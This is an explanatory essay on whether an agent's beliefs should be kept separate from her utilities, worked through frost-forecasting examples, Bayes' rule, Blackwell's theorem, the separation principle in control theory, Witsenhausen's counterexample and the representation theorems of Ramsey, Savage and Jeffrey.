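# Should beliefs be kept separate from utilities, and formed before any decision needs them?

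## What it means to keep beliefs and utilities separate

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, when they do not know what will happen. An agent is usually a person, but it can also be a firm or anything else that can weigh options and act. The standard theory describes an agent with two sets of numbers. Her probabilities measure how strongly she believes that the world is one way or another, and her utilities measure how good she considers each possible outcome. A fixed rule combines the two to determine what she should do.

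Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent's preferences really contain two separate things, beliefs and utilities. The division seems like common sense, because whether it will freeze tonight seems a different kind of question from how much a frozen crop would matter. They also disagree about whether an agent who has both should work out her probabilities without regard to her utilities, and about whether a probability is worth having when no decision depends on it.

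### Probability and Bayes' rule

A probability in this sense, or credence, is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly an agent believes something. Most people who think of belief this way, called Bayesians, accept two rules, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*. The first is that an agent's credences in a set of rival possibilities at any one time must not be negative and must add up to 1. The second is that when she gets new evidence, she must lower her credence to zero in every possibility that conflicts with it and scale up the rest by a common factor until they add up to 1 again.

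Take a fruit grower in spring who distinguishes four ways the evening and night might go.

| | Clear sky at dusk | Cloud at dusk |
|---|---|---|
| Frost overnight | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| No frost | 0.28 | 0.57 |

Before she looks outside, her probability of frost is 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15. At dusk she sees a clear sky. The two cloudy possibilities go to zero, the two clear ones add up to 0.40, and dividing each by 0.40 gives 0.30 for frost and 0.70 for no frost. Bayes' rule is the same calculation written as a formula:

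P(frost | clear) = P(clear | frost) × P(frost) / P(clear) = 0.8 × 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.30

The vertical bar means "given that". The 0.15 is her prior, and the 0.30 is her posterior, her probability after updating on the evidence. Bayesians often disagree about where priors should come from, but no step of the calculation uses the crop, its price or the cost of saving it.

One well-known defence of these rules appeals to money. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in rain and 0.30 in no rain should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if it rains, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it does not. She would then spend $105 to collect $100, whether or not it rains. A newer defence appeals to accuracy. For any credences that break the first rule, some other set is closer to the truth however things turn out. The betting argument depends on the agent wanting not to lose money, so philosophers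 who want to justify rules for belief without appealing to desires tend to prefer the accuracy argument.

### Utility and expected utility

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains how to measure it with a choice of holidays. Suppose you like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and would be just as happy with Bangkok as with a lottery giving a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, then Bangkok is 0.75. The end points are arbitrary, so 1, 4 and 5 would do just as well, but the relative distances between the numbers are meaningful. Measuring utility this way already relies on probabilities, those of the lottery.

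Utility need not be proportional to money. Many people would take $1,000 for certain over a coin flip for $2,000 or nothing, and for them the second thousand adds less utility than the first. Statisticians often speak of loss instead, which is utility with the sign reversed, so smaller is better.

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

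EU(act) = Σ P(state) × u(outcome of the act in that state)

An option's expected utility is the sum, over the possible states of the world, of each state's probability times the option's utility in that state. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, gives the example of someone with an appointment. Walking gets him there a little late, for a utility of −1. The bus gets him there early in light traffic (1) and very late in heavy traffic (−2). If he thinks the two kinds of traffic are equally likely, the bus has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, which is higher than the utility of walking. He should walk only if his probability of heavy traffic rises above two thirds.

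### Three growers and one forecast

The frost example shows most clearly what separation is meant to achieve. Since about 1950, meteorologists have used its basic form as the simplest decision in which a forecast can matter. A grower can spend C to run heaters or wind machines tonight, which will protect her crop from frost. Or she can do nothing and lose L if frost comes, but nothing if it does not.

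Let p be the probability of frost. If she protects, she pays C either way. If she does not, her expected loss is p × L + (1 − p) × 0 = pL. Protecting is better when C is less than pL, and dividing both sides by L gives the rule:

protect when p > C/L

The fraction C/L is her cost–loss ratio. Suppose the chance of frost is 0.3 and three growers each stand to lose 100 units, but would pay different amounts for protection.

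| Cost–loss ratio | Expected loss if she protects | Expected loss if she does not | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 30 | Protect |
| 0.4 | 40 | 30 | Do nothing |
| 0.7 | 70 | 30 | Do nothing |

All three growers can use the same forecast of 0.3, although they act on it differently. If the chance rose to 0.5, the grower with a ratio of 0.4 would light her heaters, but the one with a ratio of 0.7 still would not. The forecaster doesn't need to know their ratios or how many growers are listening.

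A forecaster who may announce only "frost" or "no frost" has to choose the lowest probability at which she will say "frost", and any threshold suits some growers at the expense of others. If she sets it at 0.5, tonight's forecast is "no frost", and the grower with a ratio of 0.1 leaves her crop exposed, with an expected loss of 30, when protecting it would have cost 10. If she sets it at 0.3, the forecast is "frost", and the other two growers pay 40 and 70 to avoid an expected loss of 30. Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, says that the yes-or-no forecaster in effect makes the users' decision for them without knowing their circumstances.

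Yes-or-no forecasts can even leave the grower worse off than having no forecasts. Wilks gives an illustrative spread of probability forecasts, ranging from 0 to 1 and averaging 0.3. On those figures, the grower with a ratio of 0.7 loses an average of 27.9 units a night if she acts on the probabilities, and 30 if she ignores all forecasts and never protects. She loses 35.1 if she follows yes-or-no announcements with the threshold at 0.3.

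Decisions in real orchards are more complicated. Protection can fail, and a grower faces a series of nights, where a crop that freezes on one night cannot freeze again on a later one. Wilks describes a model of lettuce irrigation in which the probability of rain at which a farmer should hold off watering depends on the date and how wet the soil is. Even in this model, the probability of rain is a separate input, and the farmer's situation determines how to act on it.

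The same forecast can be worth more to one person than to another. *Frost Forecasting and Monitoring*, a chapter from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, reports estimates by Katz, Murphy and Winkler for the Yakima Valley in Washington State. Compared with relying on climate records alone, the US National Weather Service forecasts of the 1970s were worth 34% of the total value of production for apples, 27% for pears and 22% for peaches. A forecast's value also depends on what the grower wants and what she already knows. *The Value of Frost Forecasting* (Baquet, Halter and Conklin, 1976) put the average value of Weather Service forecasts to orchard operators at $5.39 per acre per day. The figure was $4.73 for operators who maximised profit and $191.39 for those with no prior information.

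### Three claims that people run together

"Keep beliefs and utilities separate" can mean at least three things:

- (a) An agent's preferences divide in only one way into probabilities and utilities.
- (b) An agent, or whoever advises her, should compute probabilities without looking at the utilities.
- (c) Probabilities are worth computing and storing before any decision is in view.

Claim (a) is about what preferences contain. A grower who lights her heaters may be confident of frost, or she may think it unlikely but dread losing the crop. One choice cannot settle which, and the question is whether all her choices together could. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that they could if her preferences obey certain axioms, because only one probability function then fits them. His theorem requires that how good an outcome is does not depend on the state of the world in which she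 gets it, or on how likely she thinks it. Bradley notes that the economist Ken Binmore calls this requirement Aesop's principle. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a theory without it, but in his theory more than one probability function can fit the same preferences. Two such functions can disagree even about which of two events is more likely, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because some of what looks like belief can be counted as utility instead.

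Claim (b) is about method. The grower followed it by looking at the sky before moving from 0.15 to 0.30. A forecaster violates it by reaching 0.30 but announcing 0.50 because a ruined harvest would be dreadful.

Claim (c) is about when to form beliefs and which questions are worth answering. It could be true for beliefs about frost in April but false for most others.

Someone can hold (b) and deny (a). James Joyce, a philosopher who has defended Jeffrey's theory, thinks it is a mistake to expect reasonable conditions on preference to determine a person's beliefs uniquely. To get uniqueness, he would add conditions on belief directly. On this view, a person has beliefs to fit to the evidence whether or not their choices reveal them.

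One can also accept (a) without caring about (b). Savage's theorem yields a unique probability function for any agent whose preferences satisfy his axioms, however she came by those preferences. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, stresses that the formal theory does not address how accurate the resulting beliefs are, and imagines a roulette player who bets with perfect consistency because he feels lucky. *Rationality of Belief* gives a better example, a graduate student who is certain that he is among the best economists in the world and decides accordingly. His probability is well defined, even though it may come entirely from what he would like to be true.

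Holding (b) without (c) is probably the most common combination in practice. A grower may insist that only evidence should set her probability of frost, but not bother to form one in July. Bradley points out that whether to take an umbrella depends on the probability of rain and not on the probability of a dust storm on Mars, so representing the dust storm would be wasted effort. The meteorologist Allan Murphy, whom Wilks quotes, held that weather forecasts have no intrinsic economic value and acquire it only by changing what people do. This view is compatible with computing forecasts impartially.

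The reverse combination, (c) without (b), is easy to arrange. A weather bureau could file forecasts well ahead for whoever may need them, and still slant its methods towards avoiding the errors that would hurt its typical customers most. Edward Epstein, an early advocate of probability forecasts, seems to have been drawn both to keeping forecasts separate from utilities and to combining them. In a 1962 paper he insisted that the forecaster estimates the weather and the user decides what to do about it, but he also asked whether the best forecasting procedure might be the one that discriminates best among the utilities of the user's decisions, and not necessarily among types of weather.

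The three claims are somewhat connected, though. If (a) fails, the instruction in (b) not to look at the utilities becomes harder to specify from outside, because an observer who knows only the agent's preferences cannot tell exactly which part of them the agent should ignore.

### Why have two things at all?

In his 2009 post *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, the cryptographer Wei Dai asked why human preferences should divide into beliefs and values, and he split the question into two parts.

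Expected utility requires an agent to value each possible world separately and then average those values, weighted by probability. If you would rather have an apple than an orange should a coin land heads, that preference must not depend on which fruit you would get should it land tails. This condition is called independence. Dai thought that human preferences satisfy it at least roughly, and wondered why, since it is easy to describe preferences that violate it but are otherwise orderly. People do sometimes violate it. Many prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, but many of the same people switch to the gamble when the 66% chance of $2,400 is removed from both options.

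The other half of Dai's puzzle is why we divide preferences with the right structure into beliefs and utilities the way we do, when other divisions would fit equally well. He raised the possibility that the familiar division is an accident of human evolution and not a feature of every rational mind. In the comments on the post, he gave some tentative answers about convenience in computing and communicating.

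One exchange there illustrates the difficulty with a dog that barks less after someone hurts it for barking. The dog may have learned that barking leads to pain, or it may have come to value barking less. One commenter thought the first description was plainly correct, because what the dog ultimately wants has not changed. Another replied that the only change in the dog's brain may be a weaker connection leading to the bark, which is neither a belief nor a value. Either commenter's account would explain why the dog barks less.

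The question matters because we treat beliefs and utilities so differently. If a forecaster repeatedly gives frost a probability of 0.3 and it comes on 60% of those nights, she is mistaken and ought to change her forecasts. If a grower cares little about losing her peaches, we may find it strange, but few would call it an error in the same sense. Dai illustrated the problem with coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which an AI works out what an idealised humanity would want. The AI would correct people's wrong beliefs but treat their values with much more respect. If the line between beliefs and values could be drawn elsewhere without changing any preference, it is unclear why the AI should be entitled to correct the beliefs but defer to the values.

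There are three main views on whether beliefs should be kept separate from utilities. The first is that an agent should fit her probabilities to the evidence, then use them to pursue whatever goals she has. The second, long held by many economists, is that only preferences are basic, and probabilities and utilities are a way of describing them. The third is that an agent with limited time and memory should form her beliefs for the decision at hand, taking the most care where a mistake would do the most harm.

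Philosophers of science have the same argument about scientists. A toxicologist who declares a chemical safe is like the forecaster who may say only "frost" or "no frost". She has decided that some level of evidence is enough, and how much is enough seems to depend on who suffers if she is wrong. Jeffrey argued in 1970 that inquirers would do better to work with probabilities instead of all-or-nothing acceptance, which would let the people who have to act set the threshold.

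## The case for computing beliefs first

The view that an agent should fit her probabilities to the evidence before she consults her goals has its plainest support in the formulas. Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani, in *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian*, build a decision from a prior p(θ) over the possible states of the world θ, an observation model p(D | θ) for how probable the data D are in each state, and a loss L(θ, a) for taking act a when the state is θ. The agent then makes two calculations:

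p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) × p(θ) / p(D)

R(a) = Σ L(θ, a) × p(θ | D), summed over the states θ

The loss appears only in the bottom line, which gives the expected loss of each act, and not in Bayes' rule above it. Two growers who stand to lose different amounts will therefore compute the same posterior from the same data.

The data affect an act's expected loss only through the posterior. An agent who has the exact posterior can therefore throw the data away and still find the best act, for any loss that depends on θ. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues say this is why people commonly split a decision into inference and then choice. The split can lead to bad decisions when the posterior is too complicated to compute exactly, which is the case they study.

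Users can share a posterior only if they accept the same prior and observation model, and if θ is detailed enough for each of their decisions. A grower who thinks clear skies matter little has no use for a posterior that assumes they matter a lot. If another grower's fruit survives a light frost and dies only after several hours of hard frost, she needs the probability of a hard frost lasting that long, which she can't work out from a 0.30 probability of "frost". Bayes' rule doesn't use anyone's goals to compute the posterior, but somebody's goals may well have determined which outcomes θ distinguishes.

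### Blackwell's theorem

In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell proved exactly when one source of evidence is better than another for everyone, whatever they want.

Imagine a thermometer in the orchard, and an assistant who reads it every evening but misreports it one evening in ten. The assistant's reports are a degraded copy, or garbling, of the thermometer's readings. More precisely, source B is a garbling of source A if someone could produce B's signals by taking A's signals and scrambling them at random, without any further look at the state of the world:

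P(signal t from B | θ) = Σ M(t | s) × P(signal s from A | θ), summed over A's signals s

M is the scrambling, and it does not depend on θ. Blackwell's theorem states that A is at least as good as B for every decision-maker, whatever her prior and her utilities, exactly when B is a garbling of A. If B is a garbling of A, anyone who has A can do the scrambling herself and act as she would have acted on B, so A can't be worse for her. More surprisingly, if B is not a garbling of A, there is some decision for which B is the better source.

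When two sources are related this way, a weather bureau can choose the better one without asking growers about their crops. The theorem also gives a general reason to publish probabilities. A yes-or-no announcement is a garbling of the probability behind it, so no grower who interprets both correctly can do better with the announcement than with the probability.

But most pairs of sources are not ranked this way. Suppose the probability of frost is 0.3 and a bureau can afford only one of two alarms. The cautious alarm sounds on every frosty night and on half of the other nights. The strict alarm sounds on only half of the frosty nights and never on the others. Here are the average losses for three growers who each have 100 units at risk and respond to the alarm as well as they can.

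| Cost–loss ratio | No alarm | Cautious alarm | Strict alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 30 | 26 | 21 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 30 | 25.5 |

The grower with a ratio of 0.1 protects her crop every night unless something rules out frost. Only the cautious alarm can do that, by staying silent, so the strict alarm is no use to her. The grower with a ratio of 0.7 protects her crop only when the probability of frost is above 0.7. When the cautious alarm sounds, the probability is only 0.46, so she ignores it. Neither alarm is a garbling of the other, and the bureau can't choose between them without deciding whose losses matter more.

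The formulas show only that an agent can process evidence without looking at her utilities once she has it. She also has to decide which evidence to collect, and collecting it uses resources. For most pairs of sources, the better choice depends on her utilities.

### Storage, updating and communication

Storing beliefs separately from goals also takes less space. Suppose a bureau serves 200 growers and issues one of 11 forecasts, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. If it keeps the forecasts and the growers' cost–loss ratios in separate lists, it needs 211 entries, because the rule p > C/L gives the right act for any forecast and ratio. A table of every grower's best response to every forecast needs 11 × 200 = 2,200. In general, m beliefs and n goals take m + n entries when stored separately and m × n when stored as a table of responses.

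The table also takes more work to maintain. When a grower buys cheaper heaters, the bureau has to change one entry if it keeps separate lists, but perhaps several if it keeps the table. A single agent with many goals is in much the same position as a bureau with many customers.

In exchange for this saving, the agent has to combine belief and goal each time she acts. For an animal with one goal and no time to think, a table of reflexes may be the better design, and with n = 1 the table is also one entry shorter.

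In the comments on *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, Wei Dai gave a related answer about updating. His puzzle drew on Vladimir Nesov's remark that two probability functions can represent any set of preferences that a probability function and a utility function can. If all utilities are positive, multiplying each possibility's probability under P by its utility, then rescaling the results to add up to 1, gives a second probability function, Q. The expected utility of any event A is then proportional to Q(A)/P(A), so P and Q together fix all the agent's preferences between events.

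Dai answered that storing them this way is less convenient, because new evidence changes both functions. If a grower's harvest is worth 100 to her without frost and 20 with it, and the probability of frost is 0.15, her expected utility is 0.15 × 20 + 0.85 × 100 = 88. A clear sky at dusk raises the probability to 0.30, and her expected utility falls to 0.30 × 20 + 0.70 × 100 = 76. She has changed her probabilities but not her utilities. If she had stored P and Q, she would have had to update both to reach 76. With a utility function, as Dai said, she has to do only half of the Bayesian updating.

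His other answer was about communication. He suggested that evolution may have favoured people who shared priors as far as possible and differed mostly in their utilities, because such people can pass on conclusions instead of raw data. Suppose two neighbouring growers both start with a probability of 0.15 for frost, and one looks at the sky and tells the other that his is now 0.30. She trusts him, so she can adopt his odds of 3 to 7 as if she had seen the sky herself. If her thermometer reading then doubles the odds of frost, and is independent of the sky once we know whether frost is coming, her odds become 6 to 7, a probability of about 0.46.

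The evolutionary answer is speculative. People often start from different priors, which makes a probability like "0.30" hard to use on its own. His answers are also about convenience, so they could explain why we represent our preferences with beliefs and utilities even if the preferences themselves don't require it.

Another commenter on the post suggested a reason that I think is closer to how people use probability. We can often describe the uncertain part of a problem fully enough for an automatic tool to handle, but hardly anyone can write down a utility function. So we let the tool compute the probabilities, then look at the result and supply the rest of our preferences by judgement. For example, a grower's weather service can make its forecast before she has put a number on how much she would hate losing her oldest trees.

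### Counting the loss twice

The forecaster in the earlier example reaches a probability of 0.3 for frost but announces 0.5 to be safe. A grower with a cost–loss ratio of 0.4 lights her heaters because 0.5 exceeds 0.4. She pays 40% of the possible loss to avoid an expected loss of 30%.

Her ratio already accounted for how bad it would be to lose the crop. The forecaster counted that loss again, so the grower acted as if frost were worse than it is. Raising 0.3 to 0.5 multiplies the odds of frost by 7/3. If the forecaster always does this, a grower with a ratio of 0.4 will protect her crop whenever the true probability is above 0.22, as would someone who had an honest forecast and a crop worth 1.8 times as much. On every night when the true probability is between 0.22 and 0.40, she pays for protection that costs more than the loss it can be expected to prevent.

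Shading can't help a grower who follows the rule. The honest probability already leads her to the act with the lowest expected loss, so a different number will either leave her act unchanged or make it worse. If she knew exactly how the forecaster adjusts the figures, she could undo the adjustment, but then it would serve no purpose. The best case for shading involves growers who don't follow the rule, perhaps because they habitually ignore a 30% chance. But growers who do follow the rule receive the same shaded forecast, and it may lead them to a worse act.

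The error also spreads when people share their conclusions. If the neighbour who looked at the sky had said "0.50" because he dreads frost, the grower with the thermometer would have doubled odds of 1 to 1 and arrived at 0.67 instead of 0.46. She would have mistaken his fear for evidence about the weather. Some real forecasters do shade their numbers.

### Estimation and control

Engineers have a theorem that makes the division of labour exact for one important class of problems. Control theory is the study of how to steer a system, such as an aircraft or a chemical plant, using measurements of what it is doing. In a linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem, the system follows linear equations, the noise has the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, and the cost is quadratic, which means that it grows with the square of the errors and of the effort spent correcting them. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011),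 in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, give the best control in the form

u(t) = K(t) × x̂(t)

Here x̂(t) is the current estimate of the system's state, which the Kalman filter revises as measurements arrive. The gain K(t) determines how strongly to react to that estimate. Under the separation principle, one engineer can design the filter from the system's equations and noise without knowing the costs, and another can work out the gain from the equations and costs without knowing how noisy the instruments are.

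A single step shows why it works. Let x be the number of degrees by which a greenhouse is too warm, with a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 4, and suppose the thermometer's error has a variance of 1. If the thermometer reads 5 degrees too warm, the best estimate is 4/5 of that, or 4 degrees, with a remaining variance of 0.8. The grower now cools the greenhouse by u degrees, at a cost of (x − u)² for the remaining error plus ru² for the effort. Her expected cost is

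(4 − u)² + 0.8 + ru²

which is lowest at u = 4/(1 + r). If r is 1 she cools by 2 degrees, and if r is 0.25 she cools by 3.2. The price of cooling affects how she responds to the estimate of 4 degrees, but not the estimate itself. The 0.8 is the cost of her uncertainty, and nothing she does with the cooler will change it.

Over many steps, this last point is harder to establish, because the controller's actions affect its later measurements. Georgiou and Lindquist describe a common mistake in the early literature, which was to assume without proof that the choice of control does not affect the size of the estimation error. In continuous time, a nonlinear control makes the signals non-Gaussian, so a proof must rule out that the control extracts extra information from the data. This is easy to overlook because a controller knows its own past actions and can subtract their effects. They prove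 the principle for control laws under which the feedback equations have a unique solution for every possible course of the noise. Their proof also covers noise with sudden jumps, provided that the true conditional mean replaces the Kalman estimate.

Outside this class of problems, a single best estimate is usually not enough, but a weaker kind of separation still holds. In a partially observed decision problem, an agent acts repeatedly on a system whose state she can't see directly. Her belief state is the set of probabilities she assigns to the system's possible current states, given everything she has observed and done. It contains everything in her history that matters for choosing her next act, and she can update it without using her utilities.

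For example, a grower thinks there is a 0.2 probability that her trees have a pest. If they don't, the pest has a 0.1 chance of arriving each week, so after a week her probability is 0.28. Her trap catches something 80% of the time when the pest is present, and never otherwise. If the trap is empty, her probability drops to 0.07. If she had used a spray that clears 90% of existing infestations, her probability after finding the trap empty would be 0.02. To calculate these probabilities, she needs to know whether she sprayed, but not the price of fruit.

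The price of fruit does affect whether she sprays and whether she sets the trap. Her utilities therefore influence which evidence she gets, as they did with the two alarms, but they should not enter the calculation that turns that evidence into a belief.

### Witsenhausen's counterexample

The separation principle assumes that whoever acts later knows everything that was known earlier. Witsenhausen (1968), in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, used a two-step problem to show how much depends on this assumption.

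A system starts at a random position x₀, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. An early controller measures x₀ exactly and moves the system by u₁, with a penalty of k²u₁². The new position is x₁ = x₀ + u₁. A late controller then measures x₁ with added Gaussian noise of variance 1, and can move the system by any amount without penalty. The final penalty is the square of the system's distance from zero after this second move. The two controllers have the same objective and their rules can be chosen together beforehand, but the late controller is never given x₀.

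Witsenhausen proved that for some values of k and σ the best rules are not linear, even though the equations are linear, the noise is Gaussian and the cost is quadratic. In his simple alternative, the early controller moves the system to +σ if it starts out positive and to −σ if it starts out negative. If σ is 5, the late controller has to tell +5 from −5 through noise with a standard deviation of 1, and will almost never get it wrong.

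Researchers have most often studied the case where k is 0.2 and σ is 5. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous, 2025) compares the costs of several rules for this case.

| Early controller's rule | Early cost | Late cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear rule | 0.002 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| Move to +5 or −5 | 0.404 | 0.000002 | 0.404 |
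| Move to about the nearest of seven levels | 0.132 | 0.035 | 0.167 |

Under the best linear rule, the early controller does almost nothing and leaves the late controller to cope with the noise. The seven-level rule, found in an earlier numerical search by Lee, Lau and Ho, reduces the total loss to about a sixth of that. Its levels are roughly 6.5 apart, so the early controller rarely has to move the system far, and the late controller can usually tell which level it is on. In *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, Grover and Sahai (2010) call this implicit communication, because one controller signals to the other by changing the state of the system.

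Bayes' rule still holds here. For any rule that the early controller follows, the late controller's best move is the posterior mean of x₁. But the posterior mean for a given reading depends on that rule. If the late controller reads 3, the best estimate of x₁ is about 2.9 under the best linear rule and almost exactly 5 under the two-value rule. The controllers choose between these rules based on the costs, so the costs affect the observation model p(D | θ), even though they don't appear in Bayes' rule. Nobody can therefore design the late controller's estimator before choosing the early controller's rule.

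Witsenhausen expressed the early controller's problem as a compromise between making a cheap correction and making the later observation informative. With the late controller responding optimally, the total cost is

k² × E[(x₁ − x₀)²] + 1 − I

where E stands for the average and I is the Fisher information of the late controller's observation, a measure of how informative it is. In the greenhouse, the cost of uncertainty was fixed at 0.8. Here the early controller can pay to reduce it.

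Linear rules are suboptimal across a wide range of parameter values. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, proved exactly where they stop being optimal. If σ is at most 1/2, the best rules are always linear. For larger σ, they are linear only when k is at or above a threshold that rises towards 2 as σ grows. At σ = 5 the threshold is about 1.98, so some signalling is worthwhile even when k² is 3.9 and the early controller's movements are heavily penalised. Below the threshold, the exact optimum is so irregular that no formula from a very broad class can describe it.

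Lu and Li's threshold at σ = 1 is about 1.57, so for k = 1 some nonlinear rule must do better than the best linear rule, though the difference may be tiny. Telsang and colleagues had concluded that linear rules were optimal there, because they found a numerical solution whose cost matched that of the best linear rule to six decimal places.

The control theorist John Doyle questioned whether the problem matters in practice, since an engineer could connect the two controllers with a wire. Linear rules are optimal if the wire is fast enough, perfectly reliable and has unlimited capacity. Grover and Sahai reply that no real channel is like that, and that with any finite capacity, signalling through the system can still beat linear rules by an arbitrarily large factor. Doyle also doubted that the Gaussian noise and the average quadratic cost were realistic. Grover and Sahai therefore tried noise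 that never exceeds a known bound a. The early controller can then move the system to the nearest of a set of levels spaced 2a apart, and the late controller never mistakes one level for another. The total cost is at most k²a², however widely the starting positions vary. For uniform noise with a variance of 1 and k = 0.2, this bound is 0.12, while the best linear rules still have a cost of 0.959 when σ is 5, because their cost depends only on the variances.

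A single agent can face the same problem if she forgets. Witsenhausen noted that the result about linear rules had been established only for a single controller with perfect memory. A grower who won't remember this evening's thermometer reading at midnight may do well to leave the heater at a setting from which she can infer the reading.

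## The case that only preferences are basic

A grower who raises her probability of frost from 0.15 to 0.30 when she sees a clear sky must have had a probability to begin with. Other people can't see that number, and she may never have put it into words. They can see only whether she lights her heaters, which is one reason to treat her preferences as basic. Easwaran, in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, calls this the orthodox view of decision theory. It rests on representation theorems, which prove that a probability function and a utility function can describe any preferences that obey certain axioms.

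### How to get probabilities from choices

In 1926, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out a method for defining degrees of belief. He thought that someone who is unsure of a proposition gives the goods and bads that depend on it only a fraction of their full weight in her calculations. He defined her degree of belief as that fraction, in a passage quoted in Christensen's *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (2001).

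But every choice depends on both beliefs and utilities, so Ramsey needed a way to measure one without knowing the other. He started with a proposition that a person doesn't care about for its own sake, such as that a distant coin will land heads. Suppose she prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam, but doesn't mind whether she gets Cardiff on heads and Amsterdam on tails or the other way round. Her degree of belief in heads must then be 1/2.

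The coin can now measure utilities. If she is indifferent between "A on heads, D on tails" and "B on heads, C on tails", then

u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C)

so the gap between A and B is the same size as the gap between C and D. Enough comparisons like this produce a scale, and the scale can measure her other beliefs. Suppose A is worth 10 to her, B is worth 3 and C is worth 0, and she is indifferent between having B for certain and having A if it freezes and C if it doesn't. Her probability of frost is then

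P(frost) = (u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C)) = 3/10

Leonard Savage instead derived probabilities first, from preferences among acts, each of which assigns a prize to every state of the world. If the grower would rather bet on rain than on frost for the same prize, she thinks rain more likely, and one of his axioms requires her to have the same preference for every prize worth winning. To turn this ranking into numbers, an observer can compare frost with a fair lottery of 100 tickets. If she would rather bet on frost than on 30 tickets, but would rather bet on 31 tickets than on frost, her probability for frost is between 0.30 and 0.31. More tickets would narrow the range, and in this way Savage's axioms lead to a single probability function.

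In Savage's theory, an agent's preferences must rank every way of assigning prizes to states, including some that could never happen. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the example of a gamble in which the prize for heads is fine weather tomorrow, which a coin toss can't determine.

Broome also doubts that the value of Savage's prizes is independent of beliefs. How good a refreshing swim with friends is, to take one of those prizes, depends on how likely the swimmer is to get cramp, and how bad the cramp is depends on how likely she is to drown. If every prize is like this, an observer can't find anything that the agent values independently of what she believes. Broome allows that complete possible worlds, which leave nothing uncertain, might be exceptions.

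### When a prize is worth more in one state

Even with suitable prizes, Savage's probability function is unique only if each prize is worth the same in every state. His axioms require the grower to rank prizes in the same order whatever happens, so that she always prefers more money to less, but they don't require an extra $100 to matter equally whether or not her crop has frozen. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, points out that because the axioms don't imply that prizes have the same value in every state, observing the agent's choices can't show whether this assumption holds.

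Suppose she is indifferent between winning $100 in one state and winning $100 in the other. The obvious explanation is that she thinks the states equally likely and values the money equally in both. But she may think that the first state has a probability of 2/3 and the second 1/3, and value the money twice as much in the second:

1/2 × 1 = 1/2 × 1

2/3 × 1 = 1/3 × 2

The statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane pressed this objection in 1990. The same trick works for any number of states. For each state, we can divide the probability by a positive number, which may differ between states, and multiply all the utilities in that state by the same number. We then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. Every product of probability and utility changes by the same factor, so no preference between acts changes. As Karni says, infinitely many priors therefore fit the same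 preferences.

The probability that an observer infers from someone's bets can depend on which prize he assumes to be constant in value. Suppose that a crate of peaches is worth $100 after a frost and $50 otherwise, and that our grower is indifferent between $100 if it freezes and $100 if it doesn't. An observer who treats dollars as constant will infer that her probability of frost is 1/2. Another, who treats crates as constant, will notice that she is indifferent between one crate if it freezes and two if it doesn't, and will infer 2/3. Both observers can predict all her bets in dollars and in peaches.

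Financial traders routinely use probabilities blended with utilities. If a recession has a probability of 0.1, and a dollar is worth three times as much to investors in a recession as at other times, the weights for recession and no recession are 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Rescaled to add up to 1, they become 0.25 and 0.75. If interest rates are zero, a contract that pays $1 in a recession will sell for about 25 cents. Traders call 0.25 the risk-neutral probability, and it is the right number for pricing the contract even if nobody believes the chance of a recession is one in four.

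One remedy is to look for a prize whose value really is constant. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi (2026) notes that someone may prefer a dollar if there is no hyperinflation to ten dollars if there is, because ten dollars would then buy almost nothing. He suggests using a different prize, the appearance of a happy planet so far away that nothing on Earth affects it. This works for inflation and rain, but he thinks it fails for more abstract questions, such as how many alien civilisations exist, because one more happy planet may be worth less in a universe already full of them.

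### Preferences between events

Richard Jeffrey's theory does without prizes. His agent ranks events, such as "it freezes tonight" or "I take the left path", and the utility of an event is the average utility of the ways it could come about. For two events A and B that can't both happen,

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

She keeps her real beliefs about what causes what, and never has to imagine a coin that controls the weather.

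The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms, and Broome explains how they let an observer compare probabilities. Suppose an agent thinks two events, A and B, are equally good, each with a utility of 0, and a third event, C, has a utility of 10 and a probability of 0.2. If A has a probability of 0.1 and B has a probability of 0.3, "A or C" has a utility of 2/0.3, or about 6.7, and "B or C" has a utility of 2/0.5, or 4. From her preference for "A or C", an observer can infer that she thinks A is less likely than B.

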